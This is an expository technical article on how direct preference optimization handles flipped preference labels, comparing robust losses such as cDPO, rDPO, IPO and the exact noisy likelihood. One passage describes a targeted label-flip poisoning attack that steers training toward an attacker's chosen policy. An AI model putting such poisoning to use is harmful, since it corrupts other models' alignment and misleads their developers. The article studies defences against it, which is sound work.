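# Divergence-based and bounded-loss variants of direct preference optimization

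## Direct preference optimization, flipped labels and the meaning of robustness

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human judgments of which of two responses is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a separate reward model to the judgments and then train the language model to earn a high reward. DPO skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the judgments, using a binary classification loss.

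That loss treats every recorded judgment as correct, but many are wrong. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite reports of more than 25% noise in HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset from Anthropic. Researchers have proposed replacement losses that limit how far a wrong label can move the model. Some correct for an assumed error rate, and others cap the loss or drop suspect pairs. Another group replaces the divergence behind the loss (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) with a less sensitive one. Their inventors generally call these losses robust, but they do not all mean the same thing by the word.

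### The loss and its notation

A preference pair consists of a prompt x and two responses to it, a preferred one, y_w, and a rejected one, y_l. To learn from such pairs one needs an assumption about how annotators choose. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score r(x, y), the reward, and makes the choice depend only on the difference between the two scores:

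P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen, while a response with a reward higher by 2 has an 88% chance of being chosen. An annotator who follows this model therefore sometimes picks the lower-reward response, and the model's probabilities already include those choices.

The other ingredient is the reference policy. A policy is a language model treated as a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, usually after fine-tuning on good example responses. RLHF seeks the policy that maximizes expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) point out in *Provably Robust DPO* that the optimal policy puts all its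 probability on the highest-reward response as β approaches zero, and coincides with the reference as β goes to infinity.

This problem has a known solution, from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The scaling factor Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses and far too expensive to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model takes the difference of two rewards. What remains is the margin:

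g = β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)).

A positive margin means that the policy agrees with the label: relative to the reference, training has raised the preferred response more than the rejected one. The model probability p = σ(g) is the probability that the policy implicitly gives to the recorded label. The DPO loss on one pair is

ℓ(g) = −log σ(g) = −log p,

and training minimizes its average over the dataset. This is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded labels, the same quantity that logistic regression minimizes, with the margin in place of the usual linear score. (Chowdhury and colleagues add a technical reservation: the minimizer is not strictly a maximum-likelihood estimate of the optimal policy, because the responses come from the reference policy and not from the optimal one.) Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback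 through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, rewrite the same loss as a KL divergence between the distribution of recorded labels and the model's own probabilities. On either reading the target is the labels as recorded, wrong ones included.

How hard one pair pushes the policy toward its label depends on the gradient weight, minus the derivative of the loss with respect to the margin: w(g) = −dℓ/dg. For DPO it equals σ(−g), or 1 − p. The gradient of the loss on one pair is

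−β · w(g) · (∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)),

so each training step raises the preferred response and lowers the rejected one, in proportion to w. Take β = 0.1 and a pair on which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response by 5 and lowered that of the rejected response by 15. The margin is 2, p is 0.88, the loss is 0.13 and the weight 0.12. Had the annotator recorded the opposite label, the margin would be −2 and the weight 0.88, so the wrong label would push about seven times as hard as the right one. The weight is there for a reason, however. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without it could make the language model degenerate.

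Most of the robust variants keep g and change only the function applied to it. Im and Li use this general form to treat DPO together with identity preference optimization (IPO), which applies the squared loss (g − 1/2)², and SLiC, which applies the hinge loss max(0, 1 − g).

f-DPO replaces the KL divergence that keeps the policy near the reference model with another divergence. In DPO, the KL constraint enters only through the reference model (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025), so f-DPO changes the formula for the margin, while a robust loss changes the penalty for a given margin.

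### How labels go wrong

A pair is flipped when its label is the reverse of the one the annotator should have recorded. The flip rate ε is the share of flipped pairs in a dataset. Datasets with the same flip rate can be damaged very differently, depending on which pairs are flipped.

Random flips strike every pair with the same probability, whatever its content, as when an annotator clicks the wrong button. Chowdhury and colleagues adopt this model with ε below 1/2. If a correct label would favor the first response with probability q, the recorded label favors it with probability

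(1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q) = ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

A flip rate of 20% turns a 90% preference into 74%. In general, a flip rate of ε multiplies every preference's distance from an even split by 1 − 2ε. The majority label stays correct on every pair when ε is below 1/2, but at ε = 1/2 the labels carry no information.

Real labeling errors are probably not spread so evenly. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, see no grounds for assuming that errors are independent of content, and they give each pair its own flip probability. They assume that the annotator first forms a preference according to the Bradley–Terry model, and that an outside factor such as distraction may then reverse it. They estimate the flip probability from the lengths of the two responses, their perplexity (how improbable the text is under the model) and the implicit rewards. They include length and perplexity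 because long or convoluted text is harder to judge. The formula above still holds for each pair, but ε now varies and can exceed 1/2 on some kinds of pair. The majority label for those pairs is wrong, and collecting more labels of the same kind only adds support for it.

One common version of content-dependent noise is milder than it looks. Im and Li define "uncertain" data, in which the label favors the better response with probability σ(Δr/ω), where Δr is the true reward gap and a larger ω makes the label closer to random. *PORT* (2026), which proposes a token-level reweighting method, compares this kind of noise with random flips at the same noise level of 0.4. At ω = 1 the definition is the Bradley–Terry model, which DPO already assumes. At other values the labels still follow Bradley–Terry, with all rewards divided by ω. Given enough data and a flexible enough policy, DPO therefore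 learns the same policy as it would from ordinary Bradley–Terry labels with β multiplied by ω. A large ω keeps the policy closer to the reference but does not reverse the ranking of any two responses.

An adversary can do more harm than random noise with fewer flips. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) let an attacker choose any set of at most K pairs and reverse their labels. The defender sees the resulting dataset and an upper limit on K, but has no clean labels. A targeted attacker picks pairs whose reversal moves training toward a policy the attacker has chosen. Suppose 500 of 100,000 pairs concern one topic and the attacker reverses them all. Every label on that topic is then wrong, even though the overall flip rate is only 0.5%, which would be negligible if the flips were random.

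Annotators can disagree without any label being flipped, as when one prefers brevity, another prefers detail, and each records that preference accurately. The Bradley–Terry model has a single reward function for everybody, so a 70–30 split among annotators appears as a modest reward gap, and the minority's labels look just like errors. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) prove a limit on how well flips can be detected from a single label. If the true margin d is known exactly, and flipped and unflipped labels are equally likely a priori, the best possible test for a flip still errs with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|). This is 1% for a pair on which annotators would split 99 to 1, and 30% for a 70–30 pair. No choice of loss function can reduce this error, because the necessary information is not in the data. Luo and colleagues also treat ties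 as a separate case, in which the annotator has no preference but the interface forces a choice.

### Bounded, redescending, calibrated

Four properties of a loss are easy to confuse.

A loss has a bounded gradient weight if there is a fixed limit on how strongly any one pair can push the policy. DPO's weight is 1 − p, which never exceeds 1. IPO's weight, 1 − 2g, has no such limit and is already 21 at a margin of −10.

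A bounded loss has a ceiling on its value, however strongly the policy contradicts the label. DPO has no such ceiling, and a margin of −100 costs about 100. The loss 1 − p can never exceed 1. (Its values at g and −g also add up to 1, which makes it a symmetric loss.)

A loss is redescending if its gradient weight falls back toward zero as the policy contradicts the label more strongly. The loss 1 − p has weight p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when the margin is zero and falls to 0.007 at a margin of −5. DPO's weight instead rises toward 1 as the margin becomes more negative.

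A loss is calibrated if, with unlimited data, its minimum lies where p equals the true probability q of the recorded label. The expected loss is qℓ(g) + (1 − q)ℓ(−g). For DPO, its derivative with respect to g is p − q, so the minimum is at p = q, and a 70–30 split in the labels gives p = 0.7. For the loss 1 − p, the expected loss is linear in p, so the same split pushes p to 1.

| Loss on one pair | Gradient weight | Bounded weight | Bounded loss | Redescending | Calibrated |
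|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log p (DPO) | 1 − p | yes | no | no | yes |
| (g − 1/2)² (IPO) | 1 − 2g | no | no | no | no |
| 1 − p | p(1 − p) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| (1 − p)² | 2p(1 − p)² | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The second and third properties are closely related. A loss is the integral of its gradient weight, so if the loss is bounded, the weight must fall to zero, at least when the loss has a smooth tail. But a weight that falls to zero does not guarantee a bounded loss. For example, the logarithm of one plus the DPO loss has a weight of about 0.1 at a margin of −9. As the margin becomes more negative, the weight keeps falling to zero while the loss grows without limit.

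The last row of the table, known in statistics as the Brier score, has all four properties, so a bounded loss can be calibrated. But calibration is relative to the recorded labels, including any that were flipped. At a flip rate of 20%, a calibrated loss with enough data and a flexible enough policy settles on 74% for the pair whose correct figure is 90%, whether or not the loss is also redescending. Such a loss cannot undo random flips one pair at a time. If it helps, that is because the policy has limited freedom or data, and what it learns from other pairs outweighs the wrong label on this one.

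### The influence function

Robust statistics has a standard tool for measuring how much harm bad data can do. Fit the parameters θ of the model to clean data, then mix in a small share ε of bad pairs and fit again. The influence function (IF) is the rate at which the fitted parameters begin to move:

θ(ε) ≈ θ(0) + ε · IF, with IF = −H⁻¹ · (average loss gradient over the bad pairs, at θ(0)).

H is the average second derivative of the loss on the clean data, and it measures how firmly the clean pairs hold the parameters in place. The gradient weight w(g) enters through the loss gradient of a single pair, which equals −w(g) times the gradient of the pair's margin. If the margin's gradient stays bounded, the pair's influence goes to zero as its weight does.

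Fujisawa and colleagues test robustness by requiring that the influence of a flipped pair vanish as the reward of the truly better response, now recorded as rejected, grows without limit. DPO fails this test because the influence levels off at a nonzero constant. Their comparison still classes DPO as "bounded" and IPO as not bounded, but the term refers to the influence rather than the loss.

The test is a first-order approximation around clean data, accurate for small ε, but experiments in this field flip up to 40% of labels. It also covers only extreme contradictions between the label and the policy. A flipped pair on which the policy is undecided still gets the largest weight that the loss 1 − p can give. A redescending weight also cannot distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that the policy has badly misjudged, so it gives both little weight.

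Other researchers define robustness differently. Chowdhury and colleagues assume random flips at a known rate ε and show, for a simplified class of policies, that the estimation error still shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows, but with an extra factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 5 at a flip rate of 40%. Their loss does not pass the influence test. Yang and colleagues want the result of training on attacked data to stay within a fixed distance of the result of DPO on clean data, for every set of at most K flips. Vanishing influence does not guarantee this, because an attacker can choose pairs for which the policy does not yet strongly favor either response.

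## How much weight the logistic loss gives a mislabeled pair

DPO's loss on one pair with margin g is log(1 + e^(−g)). Its derivative with respect to g is −e^(−g)/(1 + e^(−g)), which equals −σ(−g), so the gradient weight is σ(−g).

| Margin g | Model probability p | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
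| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Lowering the margin from −2 to −4 nearly doubles the loss but raises the weight by only about a tenth, and lowering it further can add at most another 0.02 to the weight. A single mislabeled pair therefore cannot dominate a training step, however negative its margin is, but mislabeled pairs do tend to get close to the maximum weight.

Rafailov and colleagues annotate this factor in their gradient formula as "higher weight when reward estimate is wrong", which assumes that the label is right. The factor is just as large when the policy is right and the label is wrong. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, note that mislabeled pairs often end up among those the policy ranks most strongly against the label. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*,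 expect the same of any policy that starts from a decent reference model, because learning from correct labels moves the policy away from the incorrect ones.

There is some evidence of this in real data. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, used a 2.8-billion-parameter model to compute the margins of the training pairs in HH-RLHF and found long tails on both sides. They read the strongly negative tail as a hint of labeling errors, though a correct label on an unusual question can produce the same margin.

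### Why a fifth of the pairs can supply most of the weight

Suppose 20% of the pairs in a dataset are flipped. The policy has learned the true preferences well enough to give every clean pair a margin of +3 and every flipped pair a margin of −3. A clean pair then has weight σ(−3) = 0.047 and a flipped pair has weight σ(3) = 0.953. Multiplying by their numbers gives

- clean pairs: 0.8 × 0.047 = 0.038
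- flipped pairs: 0.2 × 0.953 = 0.191

The flipped fifth supplies 0.191/(0.191 + 0.038), or about 83%, of the total weight.

More generally, a flipped pair at margin −m outweighs a clean pair at +m by a factor of e^m, so the flipped share of the weight is

εe^m / (εe^m + 1 − ε).

At the start of training, the policy is a copy of the reference model. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026), a paper on preference distillation, points out that every pair then has a margin of zero and a weight of one half. The flipped pairs are 20% of the data, so they begin with 20% of the weight. Their share rises to 40% at m = 1 and to 65% at m = 2, only because the policy is learning the true preferences, which contradict the flipped labels.

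The example shows the pairs' weights at one point in training, which is not necessarily where training would stop. If all pairs shared a single margin, the gradients from clean and flipped pairs would cancel at m = log 4 ≈ 1.39, and with small training steps the margin would stop growing there. A pair can still reach a margin of 3 if the policy generalizes from other, cleaner pairs.

The relative weight of a mislabeled pair also depends on β. *ξ-DPO* (2026) shows for a related loss that a larger β changes both the overall size of the gradient and how it is divided among pairs. In DPO, suppose a clean pair has a log-ratio gap of +20 and a flipped pair has a gap of −20. At β = 0.1, the margins are ±2 and the flipped pair has about 7 times the weight of the clean one. At β = 0.2, the margins are ±4 and it has about 55 times the weight. However, a larger β also lets the policy reach a given margin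 with a smaller gap, so gaps of 20 become less likely.

### What the weight leaves out

Flipped pairs have 83% of the weight in the example, but their share of the gradient may differ because the gradient also contains the difference between ∇log π(y_w|x) and ∇log π(y_l|x), whose length varies from pair to pair. Annotators probably make more mistakes when two responses are nearly alike, and this gradient difference is likely to be small for such pairs. If it were half as long for flipped pairs as for clean ones, the flipped share would fall from 83% to 72%.

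Houliston and colleagues argue that updates are also stronger for responses that already have a low probability, because ∇log π equals ∇π/π. *3D-Properties* (2024) derives the same factor of 1/π for IPO. The effect is real but bounded, because ∇π also shrinks as π does. For a single token, the gradient of log π with respect to the logits has a norm of at most √2.

The margin also doesn't reflect the reference model's own preference between the two responses. Even if the reference model gives the better response a hundred times the probability of the worse one, a pair with a flipped label starts at margin zero and weight one half, like any other pair. The weight changes only as training shifts the policy's preference relative to the reference model's.

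A large model can also memorize a flipped label. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so each preference looks certain. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains that the Bradley–Terry model can match a preference that is certain only with an infinite reward gap, so the policy overfits whatever the value of β. As the policy memorizes a flipped label, the pair's margin rises from −3 to +3 and its weight drops from 0.953 to 0.047. If this happened to every flipped pair in the example, their share of the weight would return to 20%, but the policy would already have learned all the wrong labels. A low weight late in training therefore doesn't show that a flipped pair did little harm.

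### What DPO learns from random flips

Because DPO's loss is calibrated to the labels as recorded, with unlimited data it settles on the recorded preference and not the true one, as Wang and colleagues also prove for random flips. Take a response that annotators truly prefer 95% of the time. With ε = 0.2, the labels favor it in

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77%

of cases. DPO then learns log-odds of log(0.77/0.23) = 1.21 instead of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94.

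| True preference | Recorded preference at ε = 0.2 | Log-odds from clean labels | Log-odds from flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 | 1.35 |

The responses stay in the same order, but the preferences between them become weaker. Weak preferences lose about two fifths of their log-odds and strong ones lose far more, because even a unanimous preference cannot exceed log 4 = 1.39. The difference between a 95% and a 99% preference almost disappears. No single change to β can correct this, since preferences of different strengths need different corrections. The practical effect can be large. Luo and colleagues found that DPO's win rate against a model trained on clean labels fell from 45.9% at 10% flips to 34.5% at 30%, though this drop may reflect changes in order as well as lost strength.

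The order survives only because the flips are symmetric. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, analyze a more general case with two flip rates, both of which may vary from pair to pair. If ε₀ is the chance of reversing a label that should favor the first response, and ε₁ the chance of reversing one that should favor the second, the recorded preference is

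(1 − ε₀)q + ε₁(1 − q).

Suppose annotators truly prefer a short answer to a long one 60% of the time. Careless reading reverses 40% of the judgments that favor the short answer but only 10% of those that favor the long one. The short answer then wins 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40% of the recorded comparisons. DPO learns log-odds of −0.41 for the short answer instead of +0.41, even though both reversal rates are below one half.

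Qu and colleagues also show that weighting the loss would cancel the shift. Multiplying the loss by a when the label favors the first response and by b when it favors the second moves the optimum by log(a/b). For the 95% preference above, the correct optimum requires a/b = 5.7, so a label that agrees with the majority would have to count 5.7 times as much as one that disagrees. They prove that a two-level procedure finds the right ratio. The inner level trains on the noisy labels, and the outer level adjusts the weights to fit clean ones. The proof assumes that the selection of pairs into the noisy or the clean set does not depend on the true label, and it optimizes each pair separately. The procedure also needs the clean preferences, which a noisy dataset lacks.

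Random label flips can also make the log-odds of different pairs inconsistent with each other, an effect that analyzing pairs separately misses. Suppose response A beats B with log-odds of 2, B beats C with log-odds of 2, and A therefore beats C with log-odds of 4. After 20% of labels are flipped at random, the three log-odds become 0.99, 0.99 and 1.32. The first two no longer add up to the third, so no set of rewards can reproduce all three, and DPO can only fit them approximately. If the dataset compares the three pairs equally often, the fitted rewards still rank A above B and B above C.

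### IPO's squared loss

According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), the inventors of IPO were concerned that DPO may converge to a policy that always gives the same response, because it has no separate reward model to regularize training. IPO's squared loss, (g − 1/2)², guards against this by giving the margin g a fixed target of 1/2. A pair's gradient is zero at that target, and if the margin exceeds it, training on the pair reduces the margin.

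IPO's weight, 1 − 2g, has no upper limit. It equals 9, 5, 1, −3 and −7 at margins of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. A negative weight means that the training update goes against the label.

IPO is protected because its margins rarely get far from zero. As *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) stresses, IPO sets the same target for every pair, however strong the preference. A flipped pair therefore has a target of 1/2 in favor of the wrong response. If the policy has brought all clean pairs to their target of +1/2, the flipped pairs have a margin of −1/2. The clean pairs then have weight 0 and the flipped pairs have weight 2, so all of the weight comes from the fifth of pairs that are flipped.

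Random label flips have a simpler effect on IPO's population optimum than on DPO's. If the labels favor a response with probability q, IPO's expected loss is lowest at g = q − 1/2. Flipping labels at rate ε multiplies every pair's margin by 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.2, the 95% preference gets a margin of 0.27 instead of 0.45, and multiplying β by 0.6 would restore the policy that clean labels produce. This again assumes unlimited data and a known flip rate. In the experiments of Qu and colleagues, IPO did worse than plain DPO with 20% to 40% random flips.

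A model can fit a flipped label exactly and still give the better response the higher probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that IPO's target is relative to the reference model. With β = 0.1, a margin of 1/2 means a log-ratio gap of 5, so fitting the flipped label shifts the probability ratio toward the worse response by a factor of 148. If the reference model gave the better response more than 148 times the probability of the worse one, the trained model still ranks the two correctly.

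*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) places DPO, IPO and SLiC in a family of losses defined by a convex function of the margin. The gradient weight is minus the slope of this function. Because the slope of a convex function never decreases from left to right, every loss in the family gives a strongly contradicted pair at least as much weight as a mildly contradicted one. A redescending loss, whose weight falls as the margin becomes very negative, cannot be convex, so training even a simple linear model with it may have inferior local minima.

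### Generalization early in training

Flipped pairs gain their extra weight only as training proceeds, and many fine-tuning runs are short. Im and Li analyze a short run, in which the loss stays within a constant factor of its initial value. The training direction stays close to that of the first step, when all pairs have equal weight, so the result applies to DPO, IPO and SLiC.

The analysis uses a simplified model in which each prompt is a d-dimensional unit vector that stands for the output of the language model's last hidden layer. The two kinds of prompt have opposite correct answers, each a single token. The vectors of each kind cluster around a mean direction according to a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which resembles a normal distribution on a sphere, and a parameter γ measures how tightly they cluster. The labels of the N training pairs are flipped at random at rate ε, and training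 updates only the final layer. The risk is the probability that a new, correctly labeled pair gets a margin of zero or less.

Im and Li prove that if the two kinds of prompt are far enough apart and

ε ≤ 1/2 − O( ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N) ),

then with high probability the risk is at most c · exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))), where c is a constant. The flip rate does not appear in this bound. The first training step follows the difference between the average vectors of the two labeled groups. Random flips shorten this difference by a factor of 1 − 2ε but leave its expected direction unchanged, and the direction decides the ranking. A shorter difference is harder to tell from sampling noise, so the required number of pairs grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², up to logarithmic factors. By this measure, 40% flips require nine times as much data as 20%.

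The scaling is more useful than the bound itself. With the constants of the full theorem, the permitted flip rate is negative for any dataset of fewer than about ten million pairs, and HH-RLHF has only about 170,000 dialogues. The theorem also requires the two mean directions to be more than 150 degrees apart. Im and Li expect the result to hold when flip probabilities vary from pair to pair, with ε as their average. This is plausible only if the variation is unrelated to content, because errors that are more common for one kind of prompt than another can rotate the difference between the two means as well as shorten it.

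The pattern also holds in experiments well outside these conditions. Im and Li fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on Anthropic datasets that ask whether a statement fits a given behavior. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC with flip rates from 0 to 50%. Accuracy withstood higher flip rates for a willingness to make acausal trades, where the model represents the two kinds of prompt far apart, than for a desire to remove safety precautions, where they lie closer together. The instruction-tuned version of the same model separated the prompts more clearly for both behaviors and tolerated more flips, while a 3-billion-parameter model separated them less clearly and tolerated fewer. The answers in these tests were at most six tokens long, so the results may not carry over to the long responses in ordinary preference data.

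## Corrections that assume a known flip rate

Random flips at rate ε multiply each recorded preference's distance from an even split by 1 − 2ε. Three losses are designed to account for this when ε is known. In the formulas below, ℓ(g) = −log σ(g) is the DPO loss on the recorded label and ℓ(−g) is the loss on the opposite label.

- cDPO (conservative DPO): (1 − ε)ℓ(g) + εℓ(−g)
- rDPO (robust DPO): [(1 − ε)ℓ(g) − εℓ(−g)] / (1 − 2ε)
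- exact noisy likelihood: −log[(1 − ε)σ(g) + εσ(−g)]

cDPO is label smoothing, a common technique in classification that lowers the training target for the recorded label from 1 to 1 − ε. Chowdhury and colleagues credit it to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, and propose rDPO themselves.

The third loss is the negative log probability of the recorded label, assuming that an annotator chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model and some of the choices are then flipped at random. Chowdhury and colleagues derive cDPO as an upper bound on this loss, because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. The bound is loose for pairs that the policy ranks opposite to the recorded label. With ε = 0.2 and a margin of −10, the exact loss is 1.6 and the cDPO loss is 8.

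### Gradient weights

Because ℓ(−g) = ℓ(g) + g, cDPO and rDPO are both the DPO loss plus a linear term:

- cDPO: ℓ(g) + εg
- rDPO: ℓ(g) − εg/(1 − 2ε)

The linear terms change DPO's gradient weight of σ(−g) to σ(−g) − ε for cDPO and σ(−g) + ε/(1 − 2ε) for rDPO. For the exact likelihood, the recorded label has probability ε + (1 − 2ε)p, and p changes with g at the rate p(1 − p), so the weight is

(1 − 2ε)p(1 − p) / (ε + (1 − 2ε)p).

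With ε = 0.2, the weights are as follows.

| Margin g | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Exact likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 0.05 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

The first training step, when every margin is still zero, has the same direction under all four losses and differs only in length.

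rDPO pushes harder than DPO on every pair, including the flipped ones. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that correct labels outnumber flipped ones, so the extra push goes the right way on average.

The exact likelihood is redescending, meaning its weight peaks at 1/3, at a margin of −0.69, and then falls toward zero as the label contradicts the policy more strongly. Bayes' rule explains this, because the weight equals the amount by which the recorded label should raise the policy's probability that the response labeled better is better. At a margin of −4 that probability is 1.8%, and a label from a source that errs 20% of the time raises it only to 6.8%, which gives the weight of 0.05 in the table.

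rDPO and the exact likelihood weight flipped and clean pairs in the same proportion, although their columns look very different. Under both, the weight at −4 is 3.7 times the weight at +4, compared with 55 times for DPO, and this ratio cannot exceed (1 − ε)/ε, which is 4 here. The two losses share the ratio because the exact likelihood's weight is rDPO's weight multiplied by a factor that depends on the size of the margin but not its sign. In the earlier example with margins of ±3, the flipped fifth of the pairs has 46% of the total weight under either loss, compared with 83% under DPO. With the correct ε, the clean pairs have more than half of the total weight at any margin.

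### Why smoothing moves further from the truth

Take again the response that annotators truly prefer 95% of the time, which wins 77% of the recorded comparisons at a flip rate of 20%. Let s be this recorded share. With unlimited data, training stops where the labels in favor of the response and the labels against it push equally hard, that is, where s · w(g) = (1 − s) · w(−g). Solving for p gives

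- DPO: p = s = 0.77
- cDPO: p = ε + (1 − 2ε)s = 0.66
- rDPO and the exact likelihood: p = (s − ε)/(1 − 2ε) = 0.95

cDPO's formula is the formula for a random flip, applied to labels that random flips have already altered. The flips reduce the preference's distance from an even split from 0.45 to 0.27, and the smoothing reduces it again to 0.16. The log-odds fall from 2.94 to 1.21 and then to 0.67. At a flip rate of 40%, the same preference appears as 59% in the data and cDPO learns 52%.

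Smoothing would be the right correction for a dataset that overstates preferences. Suppose one in five annotators disagrees with the majority on every pair, but the dataset records only the majority verdict. Every label then looks certain, although the correct target is 80%, which is the probability that cDPO with ε = 0.2 trains toward.

cDPO also limits overconfidence. DPO keeps raising the margin of a pair with a single label, but cDPO's weight becomes negative beyond a margin of log((1 − ε)/ε), or 1.39 at ε = 0.2, so further training on the pair pulls the margin back. A policy that memorizes a flipped label then ends up 80% confident in it instead of nearly certain. The limit is still loose, because with β = 0.1, a margin of 1.39 allows the probability ratio between the two responses to shift by a factor of about a million.

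### Is the exact likelihood biased?

Chowdhury and colleagues reject the exact likelihood and cDPO because "both introduce bias in the DPO loss", meaning that the average of either loss over random flips differs from the DPO loss on the clean label. They add that the log-odds of the noisy preference differ from those of the clean one. Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues (2025) repeat the objection in *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm*, where they adapt rDPO to a method that scores responses segment by segment.

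Both observations are correct, but neither implies that the exact likelihood gives a wrong result. At p = 0.95, the average exact loss on the example pair is 0.54 and the average clean DPO loss is 0.20, but both curves have their minimum at 0.95. The gap between the noisy and the clean log-odds is a property of the data, and the exact likelihood accounts for it by converting p into a recorded probability before comparing it with the labels. The objection applies to cDPO, whose minimum moves to 0.66.

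rDPO has the stronger property that its average matches the clean loss at every margin. If the correct label gives the loss ℓ(g), the recorded label is correct with probability 1 − ε and reversed with probability ε. The terms in ℓ(−g) cancel in the average, which leaves

[(1 − ε)² − ε²] ℓ(g) / (1 − 2ε) = ℓ(g).

This matters when the policy is not flexible enough to match all the true preferences at once. With unlimited data, rDPO converges to the same policy as DPO trained on clean labels. Training with the exact likelihood can lead to a different policy, because it gives less weight to pairs with large margins of either sign. If the policy can match the true preferences, both losses recover them.

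Removing the bias increases the variance. Chowdhury and colleagues derive the variance of the unscaled rDPO loss, and dividing that loss by 1 − 2ε gives a standard deviation of |g|√(ε(1 − ε))/(1 − 2ε) for a single pair with margin g. At a margin of 3, the standard deviation is 2.0 with 20% flips and 7.3 with 40%, while the clean loss is only 0.05.

Wang and colleagues propose a loss they call unbiased direct preference optimization (UDPO):

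−log[(e^g + a)/(e^g + 1)], with a = ε/(1 − ε).

UDPO substitutes the noisy preference probability that a clean policy would produce into the DPO loss. Multiplying the fraction in this loss by 1 − ε gives (1 − ε)σ(g) + εσ(−g). UDPO therefore matches the exact noisy likelihood up to an additive constant and has the same gradients and optimum. Chowdhury and colleagues had called this loss biased two years earlier, but the two papers use the word differently. One applies it to the average value of the loss and the other to the policy the loss produces.

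### How rDPO's error grows with the flip rate

Chowdhury and colleagues prove their main bound for log-linear policies, which correspond to training only the last layer of a language model on fixed features. With d trainable parameters and n pairs whose features vary in every direction, the distance between the learned and the optimal parameters is, with high probability, at most of order

(1 / (γβ(1 − 2ε))) · √(d/n).

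Here γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the margins the policy can reach. At the optimal parameters, the corrected gradients average to zero, leaving only sampling noise, which shrinks like √(d/n). The flips flatten the unscaled loss by a factor of 1 − 2ε, so the same amount of noise moves its minimum further.

To reach a given accuracy, rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels. The factor is 2.8 at a flip rate of 20%, 25 at 40%, 100 at 45% and 2,500 at 49%. Strong preferences can require a larger increase than this factor suggests. If annotators label the 95% pair repeatedly, estimating its true preference to a given precision takes about ten times as many labels at 20% flips as without flips, because clean labels for such a pair hardly vary and the flips add most of the noise. The exact likelihood needs just as many labels for this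 pair, since both losses estimate the preference from the same recorded share.

The bound is more useful for showing how error scales than for estimating its actual size. If margins can reach ±4, γ is 0.018. If they can reach ±10, γ is 0.000045, which multiplies the bound by about 22,000. For general neural policies, the bound also contains a term that does not shrink as the dataset grows. To convert parameter error into lost reward, Chowdhury and colleagues also assume that the reference policy's responses cover the whole feature space, because preference data cannot correct the policy in directions the responses don't cover.

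### A loss with no lower limit

With ε = 0.2, the rDPO loss on one pair is ℓ(g) − g/3. The loss is about −3.3 at a margin of 10 and −10 at a margin of 30, and it keeps falling as the margin grows. The weight never drops below 1/3, however well the policy already fits the label.

When a pair has many labels, those favoring the other response counteract this push and keep the optimum finite. With a single label per pair, only the parameters that pairs share can limit the margin. A policy with enough capacity to memorize individual pairs can reduce its loss indefinitely by raising the margin on all of them, including those with flipped labels. The theorem rules this out by limiting the size of the parameters. In practice, the length of the training run and the learning rate have to limit the margin.

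When there is only one label, the exact likelihood's loss also keeps falling as the margin grows, but it levels off at 0.22, and its weight has dropped to 0.01 when the margin reaches 4.

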